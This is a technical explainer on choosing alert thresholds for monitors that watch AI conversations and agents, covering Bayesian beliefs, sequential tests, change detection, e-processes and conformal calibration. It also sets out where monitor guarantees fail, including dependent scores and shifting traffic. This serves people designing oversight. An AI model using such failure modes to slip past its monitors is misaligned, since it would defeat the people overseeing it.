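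Low base rates also limit precision. Suppose 100,000 conversations pass through a monitor that detects 90% of bad ones and falsely alerts on 1% of good ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is bad, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 bad ones and raises 999 false alarms. Its precision is 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about 100 and raise precision to 47%, while perfect detection with the false-alarm rate still at 1% would raise it only to 9.1%.

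On average, alerts with 8.3% precision are worth raising if that figure is above the cost-based threshold. With a 19-to-1 cost ratio, the threshold is 5%, and the 90 correct alerts save as much as 1,710 false alarms cost. With a 4-to-1 ratio, they save only as much as 360 false alarms cost, so the operator would do better to switch the monitor off than to use it at this setting. A monitor with good detection and few false alarms per conversation can still do more harm than good if the bad state is rare enough.

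### Waiting for more evidence when the state is fixed

So far the monitor could only alert now or stay silent permanently, but an online monitor can also wait for the next score. If the hidden state is fixed from the first turn, the monitor can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test to choose among these options. After each turn, it multiplies together the likelihood ratios from all turns so far. It alerts if the product reaches an upper boundary, clears the conversation if the product falls to a lower boundary, and otherwise waits.

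Wald's formulas for the boundaries follow from a short argument. Let α be the intended false-alarm rate and β the intended share of missed detections. If the product is exactly at the upper boundary when the test alerts, every sequence of scores that leads to an alert is more probable in the bad state by exactly that factor. The detection rate, 1 − β, is therefore the upper boundary times α. The same reasoning for cleared conversations makes β equal to the lower boundary times 1 − α. This gives

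> upper boundary = (1 − β) ÷ α
>
> lower boundary = β ÷ (1 − α)

For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a missed-detection rate of 10%, Wald's test raises an alert when the product of the likelihood ratios reaches 90 and clears the conversation when it falls to 0.10. With the classifier from the five-turn example, two flagged turns in a row give a product of 256 and an alert, while two unflagged turns give 0.04 and clear the conversation. One flagged and one unflagged turn give 3.4, so the test continues. The test takes 2.8 turns on average in a bad conversation and 2.3 in a good one. With a base rate of 1%, the two boundaries correspond to beliefs of 48% and 0.1% that the conversation is bad, so the test is equivalent to setting two thresholds on the belief.

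The formulas are approximate because the product usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing exactly on it. In the example, the test jumps to 256 when 90 would have been enough, and the actual error rates are about 0.3% and 4%, compared with targets of 1% and 10%. The jump can also push one error rate above its target. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's boundaries guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than α + β. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) gives an example with targets of 5% and 20%, where the upper boundary by itself limits false alarms only to 6.25%.

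Setting the boundaries at 1 ÷ α and β guarantees both error rates but usually lengthens the wait. In the example, these boundaries are 100 and 0.10, which makes little difference. Fischer and Ramdas shorten the wait by increasing each likelihood ratio as far as the guarantee allows. This uses evidence that would otherwise be lost when the product jumps past the boundary.

With exact boundaries, the test needs no more observations on average, in either state, than any other test with equal or lower error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved this result, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) relates it to costs. For suitable weights, the test minimizes a weighted sum of the two error probabilities and the average numbers of observations in the two states. An operator who can assign a cost to each type of error and to each further observation can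 therefore, in principle, use those costs to set both boundaries.

The proof assumes independent scores. If each score depends on the one before, the best boundaries also depend on the latest score. *A Linear Programming Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2015) compares these boundaries with constant ones on such a process. The optimal test needed 7.45 observations on average and the best test with constant boundaries needed 7.73, a difference of less than 4%. Constant boundaries seem to lose little, at least when the designer knows how the observations depend on each other. Ignoring the dependence, and so double counting evidence, is a much more serious error.

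Wald's test doesn't suit a conversation that can turn harmful partway through, because a monitor that clears the conversation after two unflagged turns would miss a change at turn ten.

### Waiting when the state can change

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes Albert Shiryaev's version of the problem, in which the state starts good and has the same probability of turning bad at every step. An alert before the change costs C_FA, and each step of delay after the change costs c. The aim is to choose when to alert so as to minimize the expected total cost.

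Dynamic programming solves this by comparing an alert now with one more turn of waiting, on the assumption that the monitor will act optimally afterwards. Let V(b) be the lowest expected cost from belief b onwards. Then V(b) is the smaller of

> cost of alerting now = C_FA × (1 − b)
>
> cost of waiting = c × b + average of V(next belief)

The average covers every possible next score, weighted by its probability. The monitor needs to carry forward only the belief, because under the model the past affects the probabilities of future scores only through that belief.

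The best rule is to alert when the belief reaches a single threshold, because information cannot raise the expected cost. Suppose the belief is 80%, and the operator could learn something that would move it to either 60% or 100% with equal probability. The operator could always ignore the new information, so having it cannot raise the lowest expected cost. The lowest expected cost at 80% is therefore at least the average of the lowest expected costs at 60% and 100%.

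*POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) completes the argument by showing that the best rule uses a single threshold. Suppose alerting is the best choice at beliefs of 60% and 100%. The cost of alerting falls in a straight line as the belief rises, so at 80% it is the average of its costs at 60% and 100%. No choice at 80% can cost less than that average, so alerting is also best there. The same reasoning applies to every belief between two at which alerting is best. Alerting is always best at 100%, where it is free and waiting costs c. The beliefs at which alerting is best therefore form one unbroken range ending at 100%, and the bottom of that range is the threshold.

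Shiryaev's threshold can be very different from the one-shot threshold. In the five-turn example, with the same classifier and 1% onset rate, assume that a false alarm is as bad as ten turns of undetected harm and that missed harm would continue for forty turns. The one-shot threshold is then 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20%, and the monitor alerts at turn 4, when the probability of harm is 47%. Solving Shiryaev's equation numerically gives a threshold of about 83%, which delays the alert to turn 5. This threshold is higher because waiting risks only one more turn of harm, and the next score will probably show whether harm has begun.

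The threshold can also be lower than the one-shot threshold. If a false alarm is only as bad as one turn of harm, and missed harm would continue for four turns, the one-shot threshold is again 20% but Shiryaev's is 9%. This is partly because Shiryaev's model assumes that every sequence eventually turns bad and that the first alert ends the monitoring. Under these assumptions, even when the probability that the conversation has already turned bad is zero, the expected future loss is 0.87 times the loss from a false alarm. An alert ends the monitoring with an expected loss of at most one false alarm, so alerting early adds little. Most real conversations end without turning bad, and an operator should include that chance in the calculation. If conversations have a maximum length, the best threshold will also change from turn to turn.

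Shiryaev's cost function also penalizes an alert one turn before the conversation turns bad as heavily as one a hundred turns before. Waiting therefore has a benefit, because the conversation may turn bad in the meantime and make the alert correct. *Bayesian quickest detection problems for some diffusion processes* (2010) shows that, for this reason, it is never best to alert while the odds of a bad state are below the onset rate divided by the cost of each turn of delay, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1. If a false alarm is as bad as ten turns of harm, this rules out alerts below a 9% probability of a bad state. The cost of an early alert should be lower if an early warning is useful, as it is for the repetition loops that De Negri and colleagues studied.

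### How much delay a higher threshold adds

An operator can also set a limit on false alarms and minimize the delay within it. In Shiryaev's problem, the probability of a false alarm is the share of sequences in which the alert comes before the change. Because every sequence ends in an alert, this share equals 1 minus precision. It differs from the false-alarm rate per good conversation. An alert is raised only when the believed probability that the change has happened reaches the threshold, so a threshold of 95% keeps the share of false alerts to at most 5%. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) uses the same rule, setting the threshold to 1 minus the permitted share.

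Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated this rule on normally distributed observations whose mean rose by one standard deviation, with an onset rate of 1%.

| Alert threshold | Guaranteed limit on false alerts | False alerts in simulation | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 12.2% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.056% | 18.6 |

The simulated share is a little over half the limit in every row, because the belief usually jumps past the threshold. Each tenfold cut in false alerts adds about five steps of delay. For strict limits, the added delay is roughly ln 10 (about 2.3) divided by the average evidence per step. In the five-turn example, a bad turn adds 1.9 to the log-odds on average, so a tenfold cut in false alerts would add only about 1.2 turns of delay. If successive flags partly repeat each other, each turn adds less evidence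 and the real delay is longer.

The exact optimality of a threshold on the belief depends on independent scores and a constant onset rate. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that researchers usually assume a constant rate because it is memoryless and makes the problem solvable. With dependent scores, the threshold is still close to optimal as the permitted share of false alerts approaches zero, under certain conditions and if the likelihoods describe the dependence correctly. This gives limited reassurance to an operator who alerts at 20%, because most of those alerts may be false.

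### Several actions and a limited number of reviewers

A monitor can usually do more than alert or stay silent. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) notes that decisions need not correspond one-to-one with states, so a problem with two states can have four actions. In this invented example, each action has one cost if the conversation is good and another if it is bad. These costs include any harm the action fails to prevent.

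| Action | Cost if good | Cost if bad | Cheapest when the belief is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0 | 100 | below 1% |
| Stronger automatic check | 0.5 | 50 | 1% to 10% |
| Human review | 5.5 | 5 | 10% to 50% |
| Stop the conversation | 10.5 | 0 | above 50% |

Each action's expected cost is linear in the probability that the conversation is bad, and the thresholds are the probabilities at which a different action starts to have the lowest expected cost. At each threshold, the odds that the conversation is bad equal the stronger action's extra cost in a good conversation divided by its saving in a bad one. A review costs 5 more than a check in a good conversation and 45 less in a bad one, so the odds are 1 to 9 and the threshold is 10%. In the five-turn example, the monitor would log turn 1, request a review at turn 2, run a stronger check at turn 3, request another review at turn 4 and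 stop the conversation at turn 5.

If a needless review cost more than 9.5, review would not have the lowest expected cost at any belief, and the monitor should go straight from the stronger check to stopping at 17%. Stopping can also cause harm. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed. They therefore train a fallback policy that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. If stopping cost 4 in a bad conversation instead of 0, the threshold for stopping would rise from 50% to 83%, and at a cost of 5 or more, stopping would never be better than a review.

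The table treats each action as final, but a stronger check produces a new score, so its expected cost should include the decision that follows, as in the equation for waiting. Krishnamurthy shows that the beliefs at which stopping is best still form an unbroken range under fairly general costs, but that result doesn't cover the ranges for the other actions. One threshold per action is thus a sensible simplification that may not be optimal. He also compares an accurate sensor with a lower-cost one that gives a noisier version of the same readings. Under his conditions, the best long-run policy uses the accurate sensor whenever immediate costs alone favor it. An operator who compares only immediate costs would therefore tend to use the stronger check too rarely.

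Some actions are worth taking mainly for the information they provide. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent whose environment can change without notice. The actions that earn the most reward may reveal little about whether a change has happened, so they use two thresholds on one statistic. The agent switches to more informative actions when the statistic crosses the lower threshold, and acts as if the change had occurred when it crosses the higher one. Two thresholds did better than one in their numerical tests. In the chat about the woman's workplace, the assistant might similarly ask what the user is planning before anyone reads the conversation.

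Human review capacity is also limited. At ten minutes per alert, the monitor with 1,089 alerts per 100,000 conversations would require about 180 hours of review. If the reviewers have time for only 400 conversations, they should take the 400 for which the monitor's belief is highest, assuming that the harms are equally serious. The lowest belief among those 400 then becomes the threshold.

Comparing that threshold with the one implied by the operator's costs shows whether the team is large enough. Suppose the 400th conversation has a belief of 12%, while the costs imply a threshold of 5%. Conversations between 5% and 12% would be worth reviewing, but the team has no time for them. The operator can hire more reviewers, buy a better classifier or accept the missed detections. Raising the stated cost of a review until the threshold reaches 12% would only hide the shortage. On a quiet day, the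 400th conversation's belief could fall below 5%. Reviewers should then leave some of their time unused, because each review still intrudes on someone's privacy.

Conversations also arrive one at a time, so the monitor cannot rank a full day's conversations before deciding which to flag. It needs a threshold based on earlier traffic, and on a busy day alerts will queue for review. Time in the queue is part of the detection delay, although most tests of monitors measure delay only up to the alert.

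### When nobody can state the costs

Any alert threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a missed detection is than a false alarm, even though an operator may reasonably object that no common scale covers both a missed warning of violence and a stranger reading a private chat. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) makes the general point that anyone who has to accept or reject a hypothesis implicitly trades false positives against false negatives. A threshold of 1% treats a missed detection as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The common default of 50% treats them as equally bad, which few people would defend for a warning of violence.

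The reply is right about one-shot decisions with accurate beliefs, but it can mislead in other cases. If we read the 83% threshold from Shiryaev's problem as a one-shot rule, it implies that a false alarm is about five times as bad as a missed detection. But the operator in that example had judged only that a false alarm is as bad as ten turns of harm. An overconfident monitor also distorts the implied ratio. The ratio is therefore a useful check on a threshold, but weak evidence of what the person who set it believes.

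A rough range of costs is often enough. If the operator knows only that a missed detection is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold lies between 5% and 20%. In the five-turn example, only the 16% at turn 2 falls inside that range. The other four decisions are the same for every ratio in the operator's range, so the operator needs a more precise ratio only for cases like turn 2.

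The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, lets an operator compare monitors without choosing a cost ratio. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* explains that the score combines the decision problems for all cost ratios. But it gives thresholds between 80% and 85% as much weight as those between 0 and 5%. For rare, serious harms, nearly all the relevant decisions use low thresholds, so a monitor with the better Brier score could still be the worse choice.

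Operators may find it easier to judge a specific change than an abstract ratio. Suppose a lower threshold would raise detection from 90% to 95% and false alarms from 1% to 2%. If one in 1,000 conversations is bad, then over 100,000 conversations the change catches five more bad ones and adds 999 false alarms. An operator who rejects the change is treating one missed detection as less harmful than 200 false alarms. Capping the false-alarm rate at 1% implies the same judgment, because it rules out the change, even if the operator never explicitly weighs the two kinds of error.

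## Thresholds that limit false alarms without a trusted prior

An operator who trusts no base rate or onset rate can still limit how often a monitor alerts on good conversations. The difficulty is that false alarms accumulate with every check. With independent errors at a rate of p per good turn, the chance of at least one in n turns is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 5% per turn becomes 40% over ten turns and 87% over forty. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per turn would keep the chance of any false alarm over ten turns to at most 5%, even with dependent errors, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the chances for each turn. But this requires a known maximum length, and a stricter test of each turn would still miss chats like the one about the woman's workplace. The methods below avoid these problems by combining evidence across turns or by calibrating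 on whole conversations.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Factories have a similar problem, because a machine can go out of adjustment at any time. The oldest solution that Xie and colleagues describe is the Shewhart chart, which compares only the latest observation with a fixed limit. A monitor that alerts whenever the latest score crosses a threshold works the same way. Such a monitor would raise a false alarm once every 20 good turns on average if it used the classifier from the five-turn example, which flags 5% of good turns. Raising the threshold would not help, because this classifier outputs only a flag or no flag.

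CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the log-likelihood ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

> new total = max(0, old total + log (likelihood ratio))

A long harmless opening therefore cannot cancel out later evidence, as it did with the plain running sum. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses likelihood ratios without logarithms:

> new statistic = (old statistic + 1) × likelihood ratio

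CUSUM uses the evidence for the starting turn at which a change is best supported, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for every possible starting turn. Over the five turns of the example, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is 0.2, 19, 4.3, 85 and 1,370.

Neither procedure uses an onset rate, unlike Shiryaev's rule, which stops once the posterior probability of a change passes a fixed level (Karunamuni and Zhang, *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*). If there is no recovery and the onset rate is small, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is roughly the Bayesian odds divided by the onset rate. The odds after the fifth turn were 14.2, and dividing by the 1% onset rate gives 1,420, close to the statistic's value of 1,370.

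The usual way to set these thresholds is to control the average run length, the mean number of turns before a false alarm if the state stays good forever. A Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of A guarantees an average run length of at least A turns. The proof uses a property that *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* also relies on: the likelihood ratio averages 1 in the good state, so the statistic grows by an average of 1 per turn. The average run length therefore equals the statistic's average value at the alert, which is at least A. The same guarantee holds for CUSUM with a threshold of log A, because the exponential of its statistic never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. The bound can be loose. In the example, a CUSUM threshold of log 1,000 gives an average run length of about 6,800 turns.

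A longer run length makes detection slower. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied the average delay under the least favorable scores before the change. For independent scores and long run lengths, no rule can make this delay much shorter than

> log (average run length) ÷ divergence

The divergence between the two score distributions is the average log-likelihood ratio in the bad state, or 1.9 per turn in the example. An average run length of 1,000 turns therefore implies a delay of at least about 3.6 turns. CUSUM approaches this limit as the run length grows. The bound also shows when a score is too weak to be useful. Xie and colleagues illustrate change detection with a mean that rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. The divergence in that case is 0.005, so the same run length implies a delay of at least about 1,400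 steps, longer than almost any chat.

An average run length of 1,000 turns constrains only the mean time to a false alarm, so it doesn't guarantee that false alarms will be rare in a ten-turn chat. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that false alarms can still be concentrated near the start. For example, a rule that alerts on the first turn of half of all good conversations, and on turn 1,999 of the rest, has an average run length of 1,000.

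According to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with an alert threshold of A has a probability of at most m ÷ A of raising a false alarm within m turns. A threshold of 1,000 therefore produces false alarms in at most 1% of good ten-turn conversations and 4% of good forty-turn ones. To keep the forty-turn figure to 1%, an operator needs a threshold of 4,000.

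The same paper limits the chance of a false alarm over a stream of any length by giving a weight to each turn where the change could start, with the weights summing to at most 1. The weights have to shrink for later turns, so the monitor needs stronger evidence to flag a late change. The false-alarm limit holds for any such weights, even though they look like a prior on the onset, and a poor choice only slows detection.

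### Evidence that can be checked at any time

If the hidden state is fixed from the first turn, the monitor can use a simpler rule based on an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, is never negative, and averages at most 1 in good conversations no matter when the monitor stops. The product of the likelihood ratios is an e-process. In the example, the average factor on a good turn is 0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average while the conversation is good.

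Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm:

> P(evidence ever reaches 1 ÷ α in a good conversation) ≤ α

A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and leaves if she reaches $100 will get there at most 1% of the time, because otherwise she would end with more than $1 on average. In the same way, an alert threshold of 100 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, however often the monitor checks. This limit follows from Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as an extension of Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single check. The threshold is also the safe upper boundary for Wald's test, but this monitor has no lower boundary for clearing a conversation.

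Sadhuka and colleagues apply the idea to agents and show that, on a log scale, the true likelihood ratio accumulates evidence against failing tasks faster than any other e-process.

The 1 ÷ α threshold is often stricter than necessary. In the example, the evidence reaches 100 in only 0.35% of good ten-turn conversations. This is below the 1% limit partly because the evidence can jump past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it, and partly because the conversation ends. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyzes this gap for sequences of limited length. If no conversation lasted more than ten turns, an operator could lower the threshold in the example to 50 and still flag only 0.8% of good conversations.

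An e-process does not require complete score distributions. Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1 and average at most m in good conversations, whatever has happened so far. The monitor can then multiply its evidence at each turn by

> 1 + stake × (score − m)

where the stake is between 0 and 1 ÷ m. In a good conversation this factor averages at most 1. If a flag counts as 1, no flag counts as 0, and m is 5%, a stake of 15.8 gives factors of 16 and 0.21, the same as the likelihood ratios in the example. The false-alarm limit therefore depends only on how the classifier behaves in good conversations. If the assumed 80% detection rate is wrong, the monitor may detect harm more slowly, but it won't exceed the limit.

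*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses this kind of condition on the average, with the 1 ÷ α threshold, to decide when a model should stop reasoning. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) extend the approach to states that can change. They start a new e-process at every turn and add them all up. They tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, assuming only that the team's average point difference before the change was at most −1 and that no game's difference exceeded 80. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector found an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

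### Thresholds from labeled conversations

An operator who has labeled conversations but no reliable model of the scores can set the threshold directly from the good conversations in a held-out calibration set. For each good conversation, the operator records the highest score at any turn, because the monitor raises a false alarm exactly when that maximum crosses the threshold. Using the maximum accounts for the repeated checks without any assumption about how the turns depend on one another.

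Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general method for limiting an average loss. For false alarms, let n be the number of good calibration conversations and k the number that a candidate threshold would flag. The method chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

> [n ÷ (n + 1)] × (k ÷ n) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The left side simplifies to (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1). With 500 good conversations and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. If these 500 and a new good conversation are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks. The monitor flags it only if it ranks among the top five, which has a probability of 5 ÷ 501, or just under 1%.

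This is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Any one set may by chance give a threshold that is too low, which the operator will then use on every later conversation. For the 500 conversations above, the true false-alarm rate has a 44% chance of being over 1% and a 10% chance of being over 1.6%.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, offer a stronger guarantee. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each candidate threshold and choose the most sensitive threshold whose bound is within the limit. For false alarms, the rule is to find the largest k for which

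> P(at most k false alarms in n good conversations, if the true rate is α) ≤ δ

Here δ is the chance we accept that the guarantee fails. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that only an unlucky calibration set can cause a failure. The table compares the two methods for a limit of 1%, with δ at 5% and no tied scores.

| Method | Flags allowed among 500 good conversations | Average true false-alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | Fewest good conversations needed |
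|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 1.0% | 44% | 99 |
| Upper confidence bound | 1 | 0.4% | 4% | 299 |

With fewer good conversations than the last column shows, the method returns a threshold that never alerts. The threshold also depends on the confidence bound. The table uses the exact binomial bound, which Bates and colleagues recommend for yes-or-no errors. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which Schirmer and colleagues use, would allow no flags among the 500. The simplest version of Hoeffding's inequality, which Bates and colleagues include only as an illustration, would require about 15,000 good conversations to allow any alerts.

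Upper-confidence-bound calibration and conformal risk control both set the threshold by counting false alarms in the calibration set. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that, for yes-or-no errors, upper-confidence-bound calibration gives the same results as split conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control generalizes.

An operator can instead limit missed detections by calibrating on bad conversations, although these are much harder to collect. Conformal risk control cannot limit the share of alerts that are false in the same way, because it requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, and this share can go up or down. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss lacks this property, the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

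### What each threshold guarantees

A limit of 1% means something different under each rule.

| Rule | Setting for 1% | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief threshold | Belief of 99% | Share of alerts that are false | Correct prior and likelihoods |
| CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | Log 100 or 100 | False alarms to one per 100 good turns on average | Correct score distribution in the good state |
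| E-process | Evidence of 100 | Share of good conversations ever flagged | Correct score distribution, or a correct limit on the average score, in the good state |
| Conformal risk control | (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) at most 1% | The same share, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable labeled conversations |
| Upper confidence bound | Upper bound at most 1% | The same share, except with probability δ | Independent labeled conversations from the same distribution as new ones |

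When the state is fixed, a belief threshold also limits the false-alarm rate. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is bad and the monitor alerts when its belief that a conversation is bad reaches 50%. The odds start at 1 to 999, so the likelihood ratio must reach 999 to trigger an alert. By Ville's inequality, a good conversation has at most a 1 in 999 chance, or about 0.1%, of ever triggering one. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 would be bad, and the good ones would trigger at most 100 false alarms on average.

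The false-alarm limit holds even if the base rate is wrong. If only one conversation in 10,000 is bad, the monitor still flags at most 0.1% of good ones, but an alert that has just reached the threshold has a 9% chance of being correct instead of 50%. An e-process threshold of 100 corresponds to a belief of 9% that a conversation is bad if one in 1,000 is, and 92% if one in ten is. An operator can therefore limit needless reviews of ordinary users without knowing the base rate, but still needs it to predict how much of the reviewers' time false alarms will take up.

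A similar result holds when a conversation can turn bad partway through but never recovers. The share of conversations expected to have turned bad by a given turn then replaces the base rate. With an onset rate of 1% per turn, that share is 9.6% by turn ten, so a belief threshold of 50% flags at most 11% of ten-turn conversations that stay good.

If the model is right, a belief threshold limits the share of alerts that are false, no matter how often the belief is checked. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) simulated tests that stopped when the belief reached 90%, and 9% of the discoveries were false, within the 10% limit. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains that stopping at a favorable moment makes some data more likely, but by the same factor under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio stays the same.

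*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) points out that a Bayesian likelihood ratio is guaranteed to stay within the false-alarm limit only if the good state has a single known score distribution. There are many kinds of good conversation, and a classifier may score each kind differently. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) shows that, with a prior over these kinds, the 1 ÷ α rule still limits false alarms, but in general only on average under that prior. Some kinds of harmless conversation may therefore trigger far more alerts than the limit suggests.

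### When the guarantees fail

An e-process loses its guarantee if the monitor underestimates how often good turns look suspicious. Suppose the example's classifier flags 10% of good turns instead of the assumed 5%. The average factor on a good turn is then 1.8 instead of 1, and a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 1% flags 1.8% of good ten-turn conversations and a larger share of longer ones.

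When Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate the likelihood ratio, they therefore set the threshold from labeled tasks instead of using 1 ÷ α. They first use some of the tasks to train a separate classifier for each step, which estimates the ratio from all the scores so far. They then set the threshold on the remaining tasks with an upper confidence bound. A poor estimate of the ratio can make the monitor less sensitive, but the false-alarm limit still holds for new tasks like those used to set the threshold.

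A similar failure occurs if the monitor treats scores from different turns as independent when they are not. Suppose the classifier flags 23% of turns in harmless medical chats and 3% in other harmless chats, and one harmless chat in ten is medical. The overall rate is still 5%, but the flags cluster in the medical chats. Among harmless ten-turn chats, the 1% threshold would flag 15% of the medical ones, 0.1% of the others, and 1.6% overall. Estimating the probability of each score given all the earlier ones would restore the overall limit, though medical chats could still receive a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

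Conformal risk control and upper confidence bounds allow dependence within a conversation, because they count whole conversations. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) makes the same point about agents. A bad search result can lead to a bad tool call and then a bad answer, but only the complete runs have to be exchangeable. Conversations can also depend on one another. Fifty chats from one user add much less information to the calibration set than fifty chats from different users, so the operator should probably sample by account.

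Exchangeability fails when traffic changes. If 5% of good conversations are of a new kind that always triggers an alert, a 1% false-alarm rate rises to about 6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for such cases that adds up the statistical distances between the new conversation and every calibration example. This bound is very loose for large calibration sets. With 500 examples, a distance of 0.1% from each adds 50 percentage points to the limit on the false-alarm rate. If all the calibration conversations come from one distribution and the new ones from another, a direct argument gives a much tighter bound, because the false-alarm rate can rise by no more than the distance between the two distributions.

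If the only change is in the mix of conversations, the operator can reweight the calibration set. Suppose medical chats were 10% of the calibration set but are now 20% of good conversations. Each medical chat then gets a weight of 2 and every other chat a weight of 0.89. Opoku and Banahene also calculate an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this case it falls only from 500 to 450, but a larger shift could make the threshold depend on a handful of conversations. Reweighting does not help if the same kind of conversation now gets different scores, for example after an update to the model or the classifier.

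Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that updates its model every week and may release at most 5% of answers that fail an automatic check. After an update, a threshold set on old calibration data loses its guarantee. They run an e-process for each of 15 candidate thresholds and use the most permissive threshold that has enough evidence of being safe. Their limit applies to bad answers that the system releases, which a monitor would count as missed detections. The guarantee allows the 5% limit to be exceeded by a margin that shrinks as more answers are released, and it assumes that the model does not drift too quickly between re-evaluations.

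The method works because the automatic check labels every answer immediately. A chat monitor has no such check, but reviewers could label a random sample of its traffic. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes an e-process that tests whether a deployed classifier is still calibrated, and an operator could test the false-flag rate the same way. If the rate doubled from 5% to 10%, a test with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm would need roughly 220 turns labeled good to detect the increase.

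## Tests of belief tracking on recorded outputs

Song and colleagues ran the most direct offline test of the filter described earlier, using a version they call Sequential Bayesian Belief Tracking. They tested it on solutions to mathematics problems, where each solution can be labelled by checking its final answer. The filter gave more accurate probabilities than a simple moving average, but it seldom ranked solutions by their likelihood of failure any better unless it received richer evidence than a single score.

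### Two ways to grade a belief

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the monitor's probability and the outcome. A perfect monitor scores 0, and one that always outputs 50% scores 0.25.

AUROC depends only on how the monitor's beliefs rank the solutions. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a monitor that rates every wrong solution as more likely to fail than every correct one scores 1.

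A monitor can have a good AUROC and a bad Brier score, or the reverse. In one set of solutions in the study, 71% are wrong. A monitor that gave every wrong solution a 5% chance of being wrong and every right one a 1% chance would have an AUROC of 1 but a very poor Brier score of 0.64. A monitor that gave every solution a 71% chance would have a Brier score of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.5. An operator needs accurate probabilities to set the alert threshold from costs, but needs a good ranking if reviewers take the 400 most suspicious conversations.

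### The solutions and the evidence

Song and colleagues generated solutions with open-weight models and replayed them in segments. The problems come from GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH-500 (competition problems graded from level 1 to 5), the 2025 AIME competition and RIMO-N (olympiad problems). The run on MATH-500 level 5 covers 134 questions with four solutions each. A manual check of 54 doubtful cases from that run changed no labels.

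All solutions to a given question went into the same set, whether training, calibration or test. Otherwise, the monitor could learn in training that a question is hard, then appear to detect flaws in the reasoning when tested on another solution to it.

The researchers used the same filter throughout and varied the evidence it received. The plain score was a single number, such as the model's uncertainty about its next token or a probe's output. Text markers were codes assigned to phrases in the solution by rules fixed in advance. For example, "wait" or "mistake" was coded as a correction, "maybe" as uncertainty, and "final answer" as commitment. A related set of markers focused on self-checking phrases. For hidden clusters, the researchers grouped the model's activations on the training questions by similarity, and the monitor received only the nearest group's number. Other versions measured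 how far the activations had moved during the solution.

For ranking, the filter had to beat whichever of several simpler monitors did best on the same test questions. The simpler monitors included the latest score, moving averages, calibrated scores and a small learned model that used the score and the length of the solution so far. Choosing the best of them after the results were known made this a fairly hard test for the filter.

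### What filtering a plain score added

The table's three middle columns give the filter's AUROC minus that of the best simple monitor. The last column compares the plain-score filter with a moving average, and a negative number is an improvement.

| Problems and model | Wrong solutions | Plain score | Text or self-check markers | Hidden clusters | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
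| MATH-500 level 5, DeepSeek 7B | 71% | +0.017 | +0.110 | +0.062 | −0.156 |
| GSM8K, 7B model | 28% | −0.007 | +0.056 | +0.077 | −0.010 |
| RIMO-N, DeepSeek 14B | 47% | −0.043 | +0.030 | +0.054 | −0.163 |
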